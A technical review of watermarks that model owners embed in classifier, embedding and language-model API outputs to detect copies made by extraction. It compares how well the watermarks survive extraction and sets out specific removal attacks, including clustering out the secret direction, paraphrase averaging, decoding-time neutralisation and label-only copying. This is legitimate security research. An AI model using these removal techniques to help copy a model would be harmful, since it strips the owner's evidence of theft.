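S = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

The index j runs over the other images in the same group as image i, and k over all other images. The temperature T sets how close a neighbour must be to count. If the groups form separate clusters, each fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, each fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69. The owner wants the groups to mix, so on batches containing triggers, training minimises the usual cross-entropy minus κ times the sum of S over the hidden layers. A larger κ helps the watermark transfer but can reduce test accuracy.

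Jia and colleagues then trained surrogates on the victim's training images, labelled by the victim. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the surrogates gave the altered answer to between 19% and 66% of triggers, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. The average was 38%, compared with 6% for an ordinary trigger set. The watermark reduced the victim's test accuracy by 0.8 points on average and 3.3 at worst, and required 1.5 to 2 times as much training data. It worked less well in deep residual networks, where surrogates gave the altered answer to only 19% to 25% of triggers.

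The main experiments do not separately test regularisation or noise, but the networks for digits and clothing contained dropout layers, a form of regularisation. The surrogates for these tasks kept 66% and 58% of the watermark, respectively, and if they used the same architecture, they did so despite dropout. Pruning reduced watermark accuracy below 20% only after test accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points.

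A copier who knows the scheme can try to separate the two groups again. Jia and colleagues gave the copier every detail except which two classes the owner had used. On the clothing task, guessing the classes correctly cut watermark accuracy from 49% to 6%, and guessing wrong cut it to 23%. With ten classes there are 90 possible ordered pairs, and the copier can't tell which guess was right.

Other researchers have got very different results with this design. On CIFAR-10, surrogates kept 41% of the watermark in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) but over 99% in *Class-feature Watermark*. Transfer seems to depend heavily on the owner's settings and the extraction attack.

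In their ownership test, Jia and colleagues assume that unmarked ten-class models match at most 10% of the triggers, but *Class-feature Watermark* measured 17.5% on CIFAR-10. The matches are also weaker evidence because all the triggers share a pattern and a label, so an unmarked model that gets one wrong may get many others wrong in the same way.

### Waves in the probabilities

An API that returns all its probabilities can carry a watermark in every answer, usually without changing which class comes first. Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, add a wave to the probability of one class. The owner picks a secret direction v, a list of numbers with total length 1, and multiplies it with the photograph's pixel values to get a single number, p(x) = v · x. If the victim gives the chosen class a probability of q, the API returns

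[q + ε(1 + cos(f · p(x)))] / (1 + 2ε)

The owner chooses the strength ε and frequency f. The other classes share ε(1 − cos(f · p(x))) equally, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, if the victim model gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a kingfisher, the API returns a probability between 81.8% and 90.9% for that class, depending on p(x).

To test a surrogate, the owner sends it queries saved from the client, keeps the answers with a fairly high kingfisher probability, and plots that probability against p(x). If the surrogate is a copy, the plot shows a wave at frequency f, which about 100 answers are enough to detect. A plot made with a different direction shows only noise.

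The owner includes the wave when training the victim, so the network learns to classify well despite it. Charette and colleagues kept the accuracy loss within 1%, but they warn that they can't bound it if the owner adds the wave only at the API. At ε = 0.05, though, the wave could change the top answer only when kingfisher is within ten points of the leading class, or leads by about one point or less.

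The design targets a copier who averages the answers of several companies' models. The other models' answers outvote DAWN's false labels, but averaging only makes the wave smaller. With eight models, a swing of 4.5 points in each direction shrinks to about 0.6, which the owner can still detect with about 1,000 answers. When Charette and colleagues ranked surrogates by watermark strength, DAWN did about as well as the wave when the copier used one or two models, and clearly worse with four or eight.

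They also offer a proof that a surrogate which closely fits the averaged answers must carry the wave. The proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't always satisfy it. The same reasoning works with unsquared distances, so the general conclusion still holds, but it doesn't establish the published bounds.

Input noise could be a serious threat to this watermark. If the copier's API adds random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value, p(x) shifts by a random amount with the same standard deviation, and the average height of the wave is multiplied by exp(−f²s²/2). At f = 30, the frequency in the experiments, noise of 0.05 leaves about a third of the wave and noise of 0.1 leaves about 1%. The owner could choose a lower frequency to withstand more noise. Charette and colleagues' main experiments don't test input noise or measure how much accuracy the copier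 would lose by adding it.

### DynaMarks

DynaMarks needs no retraining. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, whenever the top class had a probability above 90%, DynaMarks moved between 1 and 19 percentage points from it to a class drawn at random with secret weights. The top class always kept at least 71%, so the victim model's test accuracy didn't change.

The owner then compares the suspect model's probabilities on a test set with the victim's original probabilities and with the altered ones. The score is the distance to the originals divided by the distance to the altered ones, and a score above 1 indicates a copy. Surrogates scored 1.6 to 2.6, even after light pruning or with a different architecture, while unrelated models scored 0.2 to 0.6. But Chakraborty and colleagues tried only one unrelated model per dataset. Label smoothing changes probabilities in a similar way, so an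 unrelated model trained with it might look like a copy.

DynaMarks draws new random numbers for each response, so a copier can repeat a query and combine the answers. Averaging 100 answers didn't remove the watermark, because every change lowers the top class's probability, and its average stays about nine points too low. Taking the most common value for each of the other classes would work better. Each response alters only one of those classes, so the most common value is nearly always the original, and subtracting these values from one gives the top class's probability. Five repeats would usually be enough. The owner could prevent this by deriving the random numbers from a keyed hash of the query, as DAWN does.

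### Discarding or rounding the probabilities

A copier can avoid both watermarks by training only on the top label. With the settings in the experiments, DynaMarks never changes that label, and the cosine wave changes it only when the top two labels have nearly equal probabilities.

A copy trained on only the victim model's top label is less accurate than one trained on all its probabilities. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) extracted the same victim models both ways. With only the label, the copies' test accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower on CIFAR-10, 5 to 7 points lower on CIFAR-100, and about 12 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

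The copier can avoid even this loss by training on all the probabilities and then returning only the top label from their own API. The surrogate keeps the watermark, but neither ownership test can run without the suspect model's probabilities.

Rounding is less effective. If the copier rounds the probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points, a single answer may lose the wave, but the average over many answers still rises and falls with it. This is because the probabilities differ from photograph to photograph, so the wave pushes some of them over a rounding boundary. DynaMarks' larger shifts should also survive rounding. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test rounding or label-only copying, and neither appears in Charette and colleagues' main experiments.

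### Removing entangled marks

*Class-feature Watermark* (AAAI 2026) first builds an attack on earlier designs and argues that existing removal methods had made entangled watermarks look safer than they were. A watermark that shares neurons with the main task is hard to remove by pruning or fine-tuning, and methods that reconstruct the trigger often recover the wrong pattern.

Their attack exploits how owners make triggers. An owner takes an ordinary photograph, adds a pattern and assigns a different label, so the network has to learn a boundary between the original and the altered version. The copier doesn't know the pattern, but knows that such boundaries lie near ordinary images.

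The copier takes a small set of relevant images (5% of the training data in the CIFAR-10 tests), changes some of them strongly in the direction that most increases the network's error, and gives each changed image a random label. The copier then resets the last layer and fine-tunes the network on the changed and unchanged images, with a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old parameters. Adversarial training, which keeps the correct labels, barely moves the decision boundaries. It left more than 80% of two of the watermarks in place.

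The table shows results for CIFAR-10 surrogates. MEA-Defender blends images from two classes and gives them a third label, and Blend overlays a faint pattern on ordinary images. The last row shows the new design, which the attack failed to remove.

| Watermark | Watermark accuracy before and after | Test accuracy before and after | Match rate of unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 99.7% / 5.9% | 89.2% / 88.5% | 17.5% |
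| MEA-Defender | 99.2% / 4.8% | 82.2% / 81.4% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 39.4% / 2.8% | 90.0% / 88.8% | 1.5% |
| Class-feature watermark | 94.0% / 79.3% | 89.3% / 88.9% | 12.0% |

The attack removes the entangled watermark completely, since the surrogate matches fewer triggers than an unmarked model does. The paper reports complete removal for all the earlier watermarks, but surrogates still match the MEA-Defender and Blend triggers more often than an unmarked model does. An owner with enough independent triggers might still detect those two watermarks.

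At its weakest setting, one version of the attack left 91% of the entangled watermark in the victim model. The strongest setting removed nearly all of it but lowered test accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 points. A copier without the trigger set can't tell which setting has worked, so the safe choice is the stronger one, even though it loses more accuracy.

The paper doesn't test DAWN. DAWN's marked photographs have no altered version, so they have no boundary of this kind, although they lie close to correctly labelled photographs.

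### Making a whole class the watermark

A class-feature watermark avoids these boundaries by using images from outside the victim's task. The owner of the bird classifier might take 150 photographs of teapots, bridges and violins and label them all "kingfisher". A marked classifier groups these images together, whereas an unmarked one would scatter them over many species. Attacks on the area around ordinary bird photographs mostly have little effect on this grouping.

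The teapots must still share features with the birds, or a surrogate would never learn their label. The owner therefore retrains the victim model with two extra terms in the loss. One rewards similarity between the average hidden-layer responses to watermark images and to ordinary images. The other keeps the watermark images close together along the directions in which extraction most distorts the hidden layers. With both terms, surrogates gave the intended label to 91% of watermark images on CIFAR-10, up from 57%.

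The ownership test accepts an answer in either of two classes. When someone attacks the model, watermark images that lose their label tend to move together to one other class, which the owner can predict from the victim's hidden layers. Accepting both classes makes the watermark more durable, but it also raises the rate of matches by chance, which ranged from 7% to 15% across the five tasks. Counting only one class lowers the match rate for the CIFAR-10 surrogate in the table from 91% to 66%.

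Across two extraction attacks and five tasks, including text and speech, surrogates kept 65 to 89% of the watermark after the removal attack. The paper's headline figure is at least 70.15%, but its results include 64.67% on one image task. Nine other removal methods, including adversarial training, left at least 72% of the watermark in a CIFAR-10 surrogate. The victim model lost 0.1 to 0.4 points of test accuracy on four tasks and 2.7 points on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

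A copier might try to refuse queries that don't look like birds. Two standard detectors, applied to the network's last hidden layer, did little better than chance at spotting the watermark images. At best, they ranked a watermark image as more suspicious than an ordinary one 66% of the time.

### Rehearsing the extraction

Mei and colleagues train the victim against a simulated copier. The owner starts with a victim that has already learned a trigger set and an unmarked network that plays the surrogate. The simulated surrogate, with parameters θ_S, takes one training step to imitate the victim, whose parameters are θ_T:

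θ_S′ = θ_S − λ∇D(θ_T, θ_S)

Here D measures the difference between the victim's and surrogate's outputs on ordinary images, and λ is the step size. The owner then measures the updated surrogate's error on the triggers and backpropagates it through the imitation step to the victim's parameters. The owner updates those parameters in the direction that would have made the surrogate learn more of the watermark, while a second term preserves the victim's accuracy on the main task.

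On CIFAR-10, a surrogate kept 4% of the watermark without this rehearsal and almost all of it with three epochs of rehearsal. An earlier method, SSW, adjusts the triggers instead of the victim model and preserved at most 90% of the watermark. *Exposing Model Theft* (Tang, Wigington and colleagues, 2023) pursued the same goal by making the network memorise the watermark in its final decision layers.

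This watermark also survives in surrogates trained only on the top label, unlike the waves in the probabilities. The table compares this watermark with entangled watermarks in the same tests.

| Task | Entangled, all probabilities | Entangled, top label only | T2S, all probabilities | T2S, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51% | 4% | 95% | 69% |
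| Tiny-ImageNet | 44% | 10% | 94% | 90% |

Unlike DAWN's watermark, this one also survived a second extraction almost intact. Copiers who have correct labels remove more of it. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the victim's answers and the true labels, the network kept 74% of the watermark on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The victim's own accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

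The triggers in these tests are ordinary images with an added pattern and a false label, the kind that the attack in *Class-feature Watermark* targets. Mei and colleagues don't test that attack, so T2S's resistance to removal is less certain than its ability to transfer.

### Watermarked models are easier to fool

Training a victim model on false labels can make it less safe for honest customers. Zhu and colleagues searched for a single pattern, covering less than 0.5% of the pixels, that would make an ImageNette classifier misclassify as many images as possible. The pattern worked on 2.4% of images when the model was unmarked, 83.2% when it had an entangled watermark, 67.1% with MEA-Defender, and 71.0% with Bansal and colleagues' certified watermark.

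Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the network has learned, in which a small pattern overrides the rest of the image. An attacker can find a pattern that works without finding the owner's.

They also argue that some watermarks survive extraction because they damage the victim model. To demonstrate this, they relabelled unaltered images from one CIFAR-100 class as another class and trained the victim on them after every ordinary batch. Surrogate models reproduced the watermark almost perfectly. In the extreme case, the victim mislabelled the entire class, but its overall test accuracy fell by only about 1% because that class makes up a hundredth of the test set. A model with such a watermark could therefore score well on both test accuracy and watermark survival while failing to recognise an entire class, such as herons in a bird classifier.

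DAWN and DynaMarks don't create this weakness in the victim model, because they leave the network unchanged. Class-feature watermarks and T2S train the model on false labels, but neither paper measures how easy the watermarked model is to fool.

Zhu and colleagues' alternative uses correct labels. They generate realistic images that most classifiers get wrong, and train the victim to classify them correctly. They also keep a control set of similar images that the victim misclassifies. The watermark score is the model's accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the control set. This score was close to zero for unmarked models and 68 to 88% for surrogates, and the pattern attack succeeded on only 2.5% of images. Regularisation should be less likely to suppress these marks, since they don't contradict similar training images. However, a copier who improved the surrogate until it classified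 both sets correctly would bring the score back to zero.

### What each design requires

Published tests of regularisation and noise cover few of these designs, and none of the papers reports training a surrogate with DP-SGD. A surrogate learns these watermarks from thousands of answers, so they may survive both DP-SGD and ordinary regularisation, much as radioactive data survived DP-SGD.

| Design | What the owner must do | Victim's accuracy loss | Result in surrogates | Tests of regularisation or noise |
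|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | Retrain the victim | 0.8 points on average | 19–66% above unmarked models | *Class-feature Watermark*: strong image changes with random labels removed it for 0.6 points |
| Cosine watermark | Retrain the victim; API alone possible, with less control over accuracy | Within 1% | Detectable after averaging eight models | None in the main experiments |
| DynaMarks | Alter answers at the API | None | Score of 1.6–2.6, where 1 indicates a copy | None |
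| Class-feature watermark | Retrain the victim | 0.1–2.7 points | 81–97% | Same paper: 65–89% left after its own attack, which cost the CIFAR-10 surrogate 0.4 points |
| T2S | Fine-tune the victim against a simulated copy | 0.1–0.5 points | 94–100% with probabilities, 69–98% with labels | None; pruning and lower numerical precision only |
| Hard images with correct labels | Retrain the victim | 0.3 points on ImageNette | 68–88% | None in the main removal tests |

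## Language-model and text-embedding APIs

Many APIs return generated text or embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text) rather than a class. These answers are rarely just right or wrong, so the owner can change many of them slightly instead of falsifying a few. A surrogate then learns the watermark as a general pattern, which regularisation is less likely to suppress than DAWN's isolated false answers. But if many answers share a pattern, someone copying the model may be able to estimate and cancel it.

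### Pulling embeddings towards a secret direction

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Customers use embeddings to search documents or to train small classifiers such as spam filters. A copier sends many texts to the service and trains a surrogate model to return the same embeddings.

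Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced EmbMarker, the first watermark for these services. The owner chooses 20 trigger words, each of which occurs in 0.5 to 1% of texts, and a secret target embedding t. If a text has the original embedding e and contains k of the trigger words, the API returns

(1 − Q)e + Qt, rescaled to length 1, where Q = min(k, 4)/4

If a text contains one trigger word, the API mixes three parts of the original embedding with one part of the target embedding. If the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original and 0.32 with the target. If the text contains four or more trigger words, the API returns the target itself. If trigger words occur independently, between 10% and 18% of texts contain at least one. This is far more than DAWN's share of marked responses, but most of these texts contain only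 one trigger word, so their embeddings change little.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it short texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words. A copy should place the trigger texts closer to the target than the ordinary ones. A standard statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the trigger words had no effect. Peng and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.005 as evidence of copying.

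The researchers used an OpenAI embedding service as the victim and added the marks themselves. On four collections of film reviews, news and emails, the surrogates' p-values were below 10⁻⁵, and classifiers trained on the marked embeddings lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. Surrogates responded strongly to texts with four trigger words even when their training data contained no such texts, so they had learned a rule about the words instead of memorising individual texts.

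### Finding the secret direction

In *WARDEN*, Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) showed that a copier can find EmbMarker's target without knowing the trigger words. The copier groups the API's embeddings into clusters and compares them with embeddings of the same texts from a public model. Two texts that share trigger words but have little else in common are closer together in the API's embeddings than in the public model's. The copier collects these suspicious pairs, estimates the directions they share, and subtracts those directions from every embedding before training the surrogate.

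The directions the copier removed contained almost all of the target, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The table shows the ownership test results and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings.

| Dataset | p-value before attack | p-value after attack | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | Below 10⁻³ | Above 0.04 | 93.1% / 90.5% |
| News (MIND) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Above 0.21 | 77.2% / 75.5% |
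| News (AG News) | Below 10⁻⁹ | Above 0.22 | 93.5% / 92.9% |
| Emails (Enron) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Above 0.62 | 94.6% / 95.6% |

The attack can reduce accuracy more on unmarked embeddings than on marked ones, and a copier may not know which kind they have. On unmarked embeddings of film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. This drop of 6.4 points is larger than on any marked dataset, though Shetty and colleagues call the loss of quality minor. The drop is probably larger because the directions the copier removes from unmarked embeddings represent real differences in meaning.

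WARDEN, an improved watermark, divides the trigger words among several secret targets. The owner tests for each target separately and accuses the suspect if any test succeeds. On the emails, raising the number of targets from two to five reduced the cosine similarity between the least well recovered target and the copier's estimate of it from 0.99 to 0.95. This small drop roughly doubles the part of the target that the copier fails to remove, from 14% of its length to 30%.

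Using the best of several tests also makes false accusations more likely. With five independent tests and a threshold of 0.005, an unmarked model has about a 2.5% chance of being flagged by at least one. The owner can correct for this by dividing the threshold by five. But Shetty and colleagues found that using many targets can also cause false matches, because one target may happen to resemble the real meaning of its trigger words. The owner has to check for this on unmarked models, as with DAWN's chance match rate.

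### Rewording the queries and rearranging the answers

A copier can also attack trigger words by rewording each text several times and averaging the embeddings. Some rewordings drop the trigger word, which weakens the watermark. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) tried this against WARDEN on the emails. They measured how often the test ranked a trigger text closer to the target than an ordinary text. Rewording reduced the rate from 97% to between 67 and 72%, where guessing would give 50%, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

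The WET watermark has no trigger words. The API multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix T, and the owner tests a suspect model by applying the inverse of T to its embeddings and comparing the results with the original embeddings. Averaging doesn't remove the watermark, because the average of several watermarked embeddings equals T times a weighted average of the originals.

WET has a different weakness. A copier can shift every number in the surrogate's embeddings 100 places along the list. This leaves all the similarities between embeddings unchanged, so customers lose nothing, but the owner's inverse matrix no longer works on them. An owner who suspected a shift could try every possible one, but a copier could choose a more complicated rearrangement.

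Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, designed GeoMark to withstand all of these attacks. The owner uses the embedding of a real text as the secret target and picks five other texts, called anchors, whose embeddings lie far from the target and from one another. The API marks the 4% of embeddings nearest to each anchor, or about 20% of the total, by adding 0.4 times the target. A reworded text usually stays near the same anchor, so it still receives the mark. To test ownership, the owner has the suspect's API embed the target text too, and measures distances from the result. If the copier has rearranged the numbers in each embedding, the target's numbers are rearranged in the same way.

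The table gives the weakest result for each watermark across the same four datasets. EspeW writes its mark into selected positions of the embedding.

| Watermark | No attack | Clustering attack | Rewording by GPT-4o-mini | Shifted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | Below 10⁻⁹ | Above 0.05 | Above 0.15 | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| EspeW | Below 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻⁸ | Above 0.11 | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| WET | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Above 0.96 |
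| GeoMark | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |

GeoMark's weakest result, a p-value just below 0.002, came from rewording film reviews by machine translation. Chen and colleagues count anything below 0.05 as proof, a threshold far too lenient for accusing companies. Among 1,000 models that were not copies, about two would have a p-value as low as 0.002. The owner could strengthen the evidence by testing with more texts.

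Chen and colleagues also tested unmarked surrogates. GeoMark's p-values stayed above 0.38, but their reconstruction of another recent design, RegionMarker, gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ on both news datasets, so a provider relying on it would have accused innocent companies. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes another watermark that adapts to a text's meaning.

These tests provide little direct evidence about regularisation, but they included some of it. Chen and colleagues built their surrogates on BERT, a language model that normally trains with dropout, and used an optimiser that normally applies weight decay, and the watermarks still transferred.

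### Adding noise to embeddings

Adding random noise is a poor way to remove these watermarks. Shetty and colleagues added noise to embeddings protected by WET and found that accuracy collapsed before the watermark became undetectable. The 2025 thesis *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* describes the same pattern on four datasets.

If a copier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 1,536 numbers in an embedding of length 1, the noise is about twice as long as the embedding, and the noisy version has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the clean one. A customer who needs the embedding of one particular text gets a much less accurate one, but the owner tests for the watermark by averaging over many texts. If EmbMarker's two groups of test texts differed by 0.04 in their average similarity to the target, the noise would shrink this difference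 to about 0.018. With 250 texts in each group, the noise would also add a random error of only about 0.002 to the difference.

Adding the noise before training helps the copier even less. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error learns the average response for each kind of text, and averaging cancels most of the random noise but not the watermark.

A copier can do better by looking for regularities. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (2024), the paper that introduced EspeW, tests an attack that finds unusually common values at each position and sets them to zero. Strong versions of the attack badly damaged the embeddings, reducing their cosine similarity to clean embeddings to 0.45 at one setting.

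### Replacing words in generated text

An API that generates text can carry a watermark in its choice of words. In a word-substitution scheme, the owner lists words with interchangeable synonyms, such as "big", "large" and "huge", and a secret hash determines which one the API uses. A surrogate model trained on the API's responses learns to favour the same words. The owner then counts how often a suspect model uses them.

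Testing for a watermark based on word choice depends on knowing how often an unmarked model would choose the same words. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested a 2022 scheme with three options per word, which assumes that an unmarked model picks each option a third of the time. With five answers, it identified at least 94% of copies but also wrongly flagged unmarked models in 76 to 80% of trials. With 20 answers, it flagged nearly all unmarked models.

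A likely reason is that neither people nor language models use synonyms equally often. If a preferred word accounts for half of ordinary usage, an unmarked model will use it about 50 times in 100. The scheme's assumption puts the chance of that below one in 1,000, so the test treats the model as a copy. DAWN's formula has a similar flaw, but it usually understates the evidence.

### Favouring a secret set of words

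Sampling watermarks change how a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. In KGW, a widely studied design, the software hashes the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount δ, which multiplies their odds against red tokens by e^δ. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so a word that is green after "grey" may be red after "young".

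Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and all tokens are equally likely, the share of green tokens rises from 25% to 71%. If a red token has a probability of 99.9%, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore rarely changes words that matter, but it is weak in text with few free choices, such as calculations.

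To test a text of T tokens, the owner counts the green ones, G, and computes

z = (G − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T)

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, an unmarked writer would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text contains 80, z is 4.9, which would happen by chance about once in two million texts.

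A surrogate usually shows a weaker bias. If 27% of its tokens are green, a 200-token sample has 54 green tokens and a z-score of 0.65, while a 10,000-token sample has 2,700 and a z-score of 4.6. If the bias stays the same, the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the owner can compensate for a weak watermark by collecting more text.

SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, achieves a similar effect with a different method. It draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them in a knockout tournament. Secret scores, which again depend on the preceding tokens, determine the winners of each round. The owner tests a text by averaging the secret scores of its tokens.

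### Why a surrogate inherits the bias

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. If the victim tends to follow "the" with tokens from one green list, a surrogate trained on its answers is trained on that pattern thousands of times and learns it along with grammar and facts. It then shows the same pattern on new subjects. The owner can test the surrogate with any prompts, without knowing which questions the copier asked.

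Because every answer carries the mark, a copier loses several of the options it has against DAWN. The copier has no trigger set to find and no unmarked answers to filter for, and discarding half of the answers leaves the same bias in the rest. It also can't block the test by recognising saved queries, because the test can use any ordinary conversation. Regularisation and DP-SGD should do little to remove a preference that so many examples support, as with marks that shift thousands of images in one direction.

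A watermark with a single key for all customers doesn't show who copied the model. It may also implicate a developer who never used the API but trained on web pages containing text generated by the victim model. Giving each customer a separate key would help with both problems, but a copier could spread the queries over many accounts.

The number of preceding tokens that determine the green list also matters. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained surrogates on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs and tested each surrogate's output a million tokens at a time.

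| Preceding tokens used | KGW, median p-value | SynthID-Text, median p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| One | 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| Two | 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The smallest numbers only mean that the result is beyond doubt under the statistical formula. With longer contexts, the surrogate sees each one too rarely to learn its list of preferred tokens. Pan and colleagues found almost no inherited bias after contexts that made up less than 0.005% of those in the training data. The owner therefore has to use short contexts, but these also make it easier for a copier to estimate the secret preferences.

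### Removing an inherited text watermark

In their ACL 2025 study, Pan and colleagues used GLM-4-9b-chat as the victim and Llama-7b and Llama-3.2-1b as surrogates. They tested three ways of removing the watermark, none of which needs the secret key or access to the owner's test. Plain rewording passes the victim's answers through a paraphrasing model before training. Targeted rewording also steers the paraphraser away from preferences the copier suspects belong to the watermark. Neutralisation leaves the training data unchanged and counteracts those preferences when the trained surrogate generates text.

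The next table gives median p-values for Llama-7b at the largest amount of text tested in each case.

| Watermark and preceding tokens | Text tested | No removal | Plain rewording | Targeted rewording | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, none | 3,000 tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| KGW, one | 30,000 tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| KGW, two | 1 million tokens | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
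| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 tokens | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, one | 30,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that neutralisation leaves some of the watermark in place. They conclude that neutralisation and targeted rewording both remove it completely, because the p-values stay above 0.01. But for neutralisation, with KGW and one preceding token, the p-value fell from 0.099 for 10,000 tokens to 0.034 for 20,000 and 0.012 for 30,000. The corresponding z scores of 1.29, 1.83 and 2.24 grow almost exactly with the square root of the number of tokens, as they would if a small, constant bias remained. If the trend continues, 150,000 tokens would give a z score of 5 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. SynthID-Text with one preceding token shows a similar trend. The owner may therefore still be able to identify a neutralised surrogate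 by collecting several times as much text as Pan and colleagues tested.

Targeted rewording shows no such trend, but it harms the surrogate. On MT-Bench, which rates written answers out of ten, Llama-7b scored 2.64 before it learned from the victim.

| Watermark and preceding tokens | No removal | Plain rewording | Targeted rewording | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, none | 3.86 | 3.04 | 2.76 | 3.67 |
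| KGW, one | 3.99 | 3.40 | 2.94 | 4.02 |
| KGW, two | 4.11 | 3.27 | 3.04 | 3.99 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 4.14 | 3.27 | 2.01 | 4.13 |
| SynthID-Text, one | 4.24 | 3.05 | 2.84 | 4.12 |

With the KGW watermark and one preceding token, training the surrogate on the victim's answers raised its score by 1.35 points, and targeted rewording left only 0.30 of that gain. In one case, the surrogate ended up worse than before training. Neutralisation kept nearly all the gain and lowered scores only slightly on two multiple-choice tests. It adds about 0.007 seconds per token, or seven seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens, which customers might notice.

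Owners need to test keys on unmarked models before use. An unmarked model should have a median p-value of about 0.5, but for SynthID-Text with a fixed set of preferences, the unmarked surrogate's median was 0.97 at 1,000 tokens and 0.999 at 3,000. The surrogate apparently used the secretly preferred words less often than chance would predict. With another key, it might use them more often, and testing more text would then strengthen the false evidence against an unmarked model.

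### Mixing answers from several sources

A copier who trains on several companies' answers can weaken their text watermarks without trying to. When Pan and colleagues took half of the training data from a model watermarked with KGW and half from one watermarked with SynthID-Text, the p-value for KGW rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Each z score fell by roughly half, so an owner would need about four to six times as much text to get equally strong evidence. If two companies used exactly opposite green lists, their watermarks would cancel, and more text wouldn't help.

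The same arithmetic applies when each account has its own key. If a copier spreads the queries evenly over 100 accounts, each key's signal falls to about a hundredth of its strength, and the owner needs about 10,000 times as much text to detect it. As with DAWN, the owner would first have to work out which accounts belonged to the same copier.

### Rewriting reasoning traces

Some language models write out their steps as they solve a problem, producing a reasoning trace. Copiers value these traces because a surrogate trained on them learns how to reach an answer. Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the victim's traces before the API returned them. In one version, it rewrote them to try to make them less useful for training. In another, it hid a secret pair such as "x137 = 666" in 10% of the traces while keeping the steps and the final answer the same. To test a suspect model,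 the owner prompts it with the first half of the pair and checks whether it supplies the second.

The victim was a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the surrogates were trained on its solutions to school mathematics problems. In the table, the figure before the slash is how often the test identified copies, and the figure after it is how often the test wrongly flagged unmarked models.

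| Surrogate | Five test queries | Twenty test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

KGW did much worse in the same experiment. With 20 queries, it identified none of the Llama surrogates and 88% of the Qwen ones, and it reduced the victim's accuracy from 89% to 71%. Mathematics leaves little choice of words, and these surrogates were trained on only a few thousand problems, compared with the 200,000 answers in Pan and colleagues' study. Most contexts probably appeared too rarely in the training data for the surrogates to learn the green lists. The rewritten traces raised the victim's accuracy to 91%, because the second model corrected some of the victim's mistakes.

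The secret pair is more like a trigger set than a sampling watermark, since it affects only one kind of prompt. Regularisation is less likely to suppress this pair than to suppress DAWN's marks, because the pair appears in hundreds of traces, while each of DAWN's marks appears only once in the training data.

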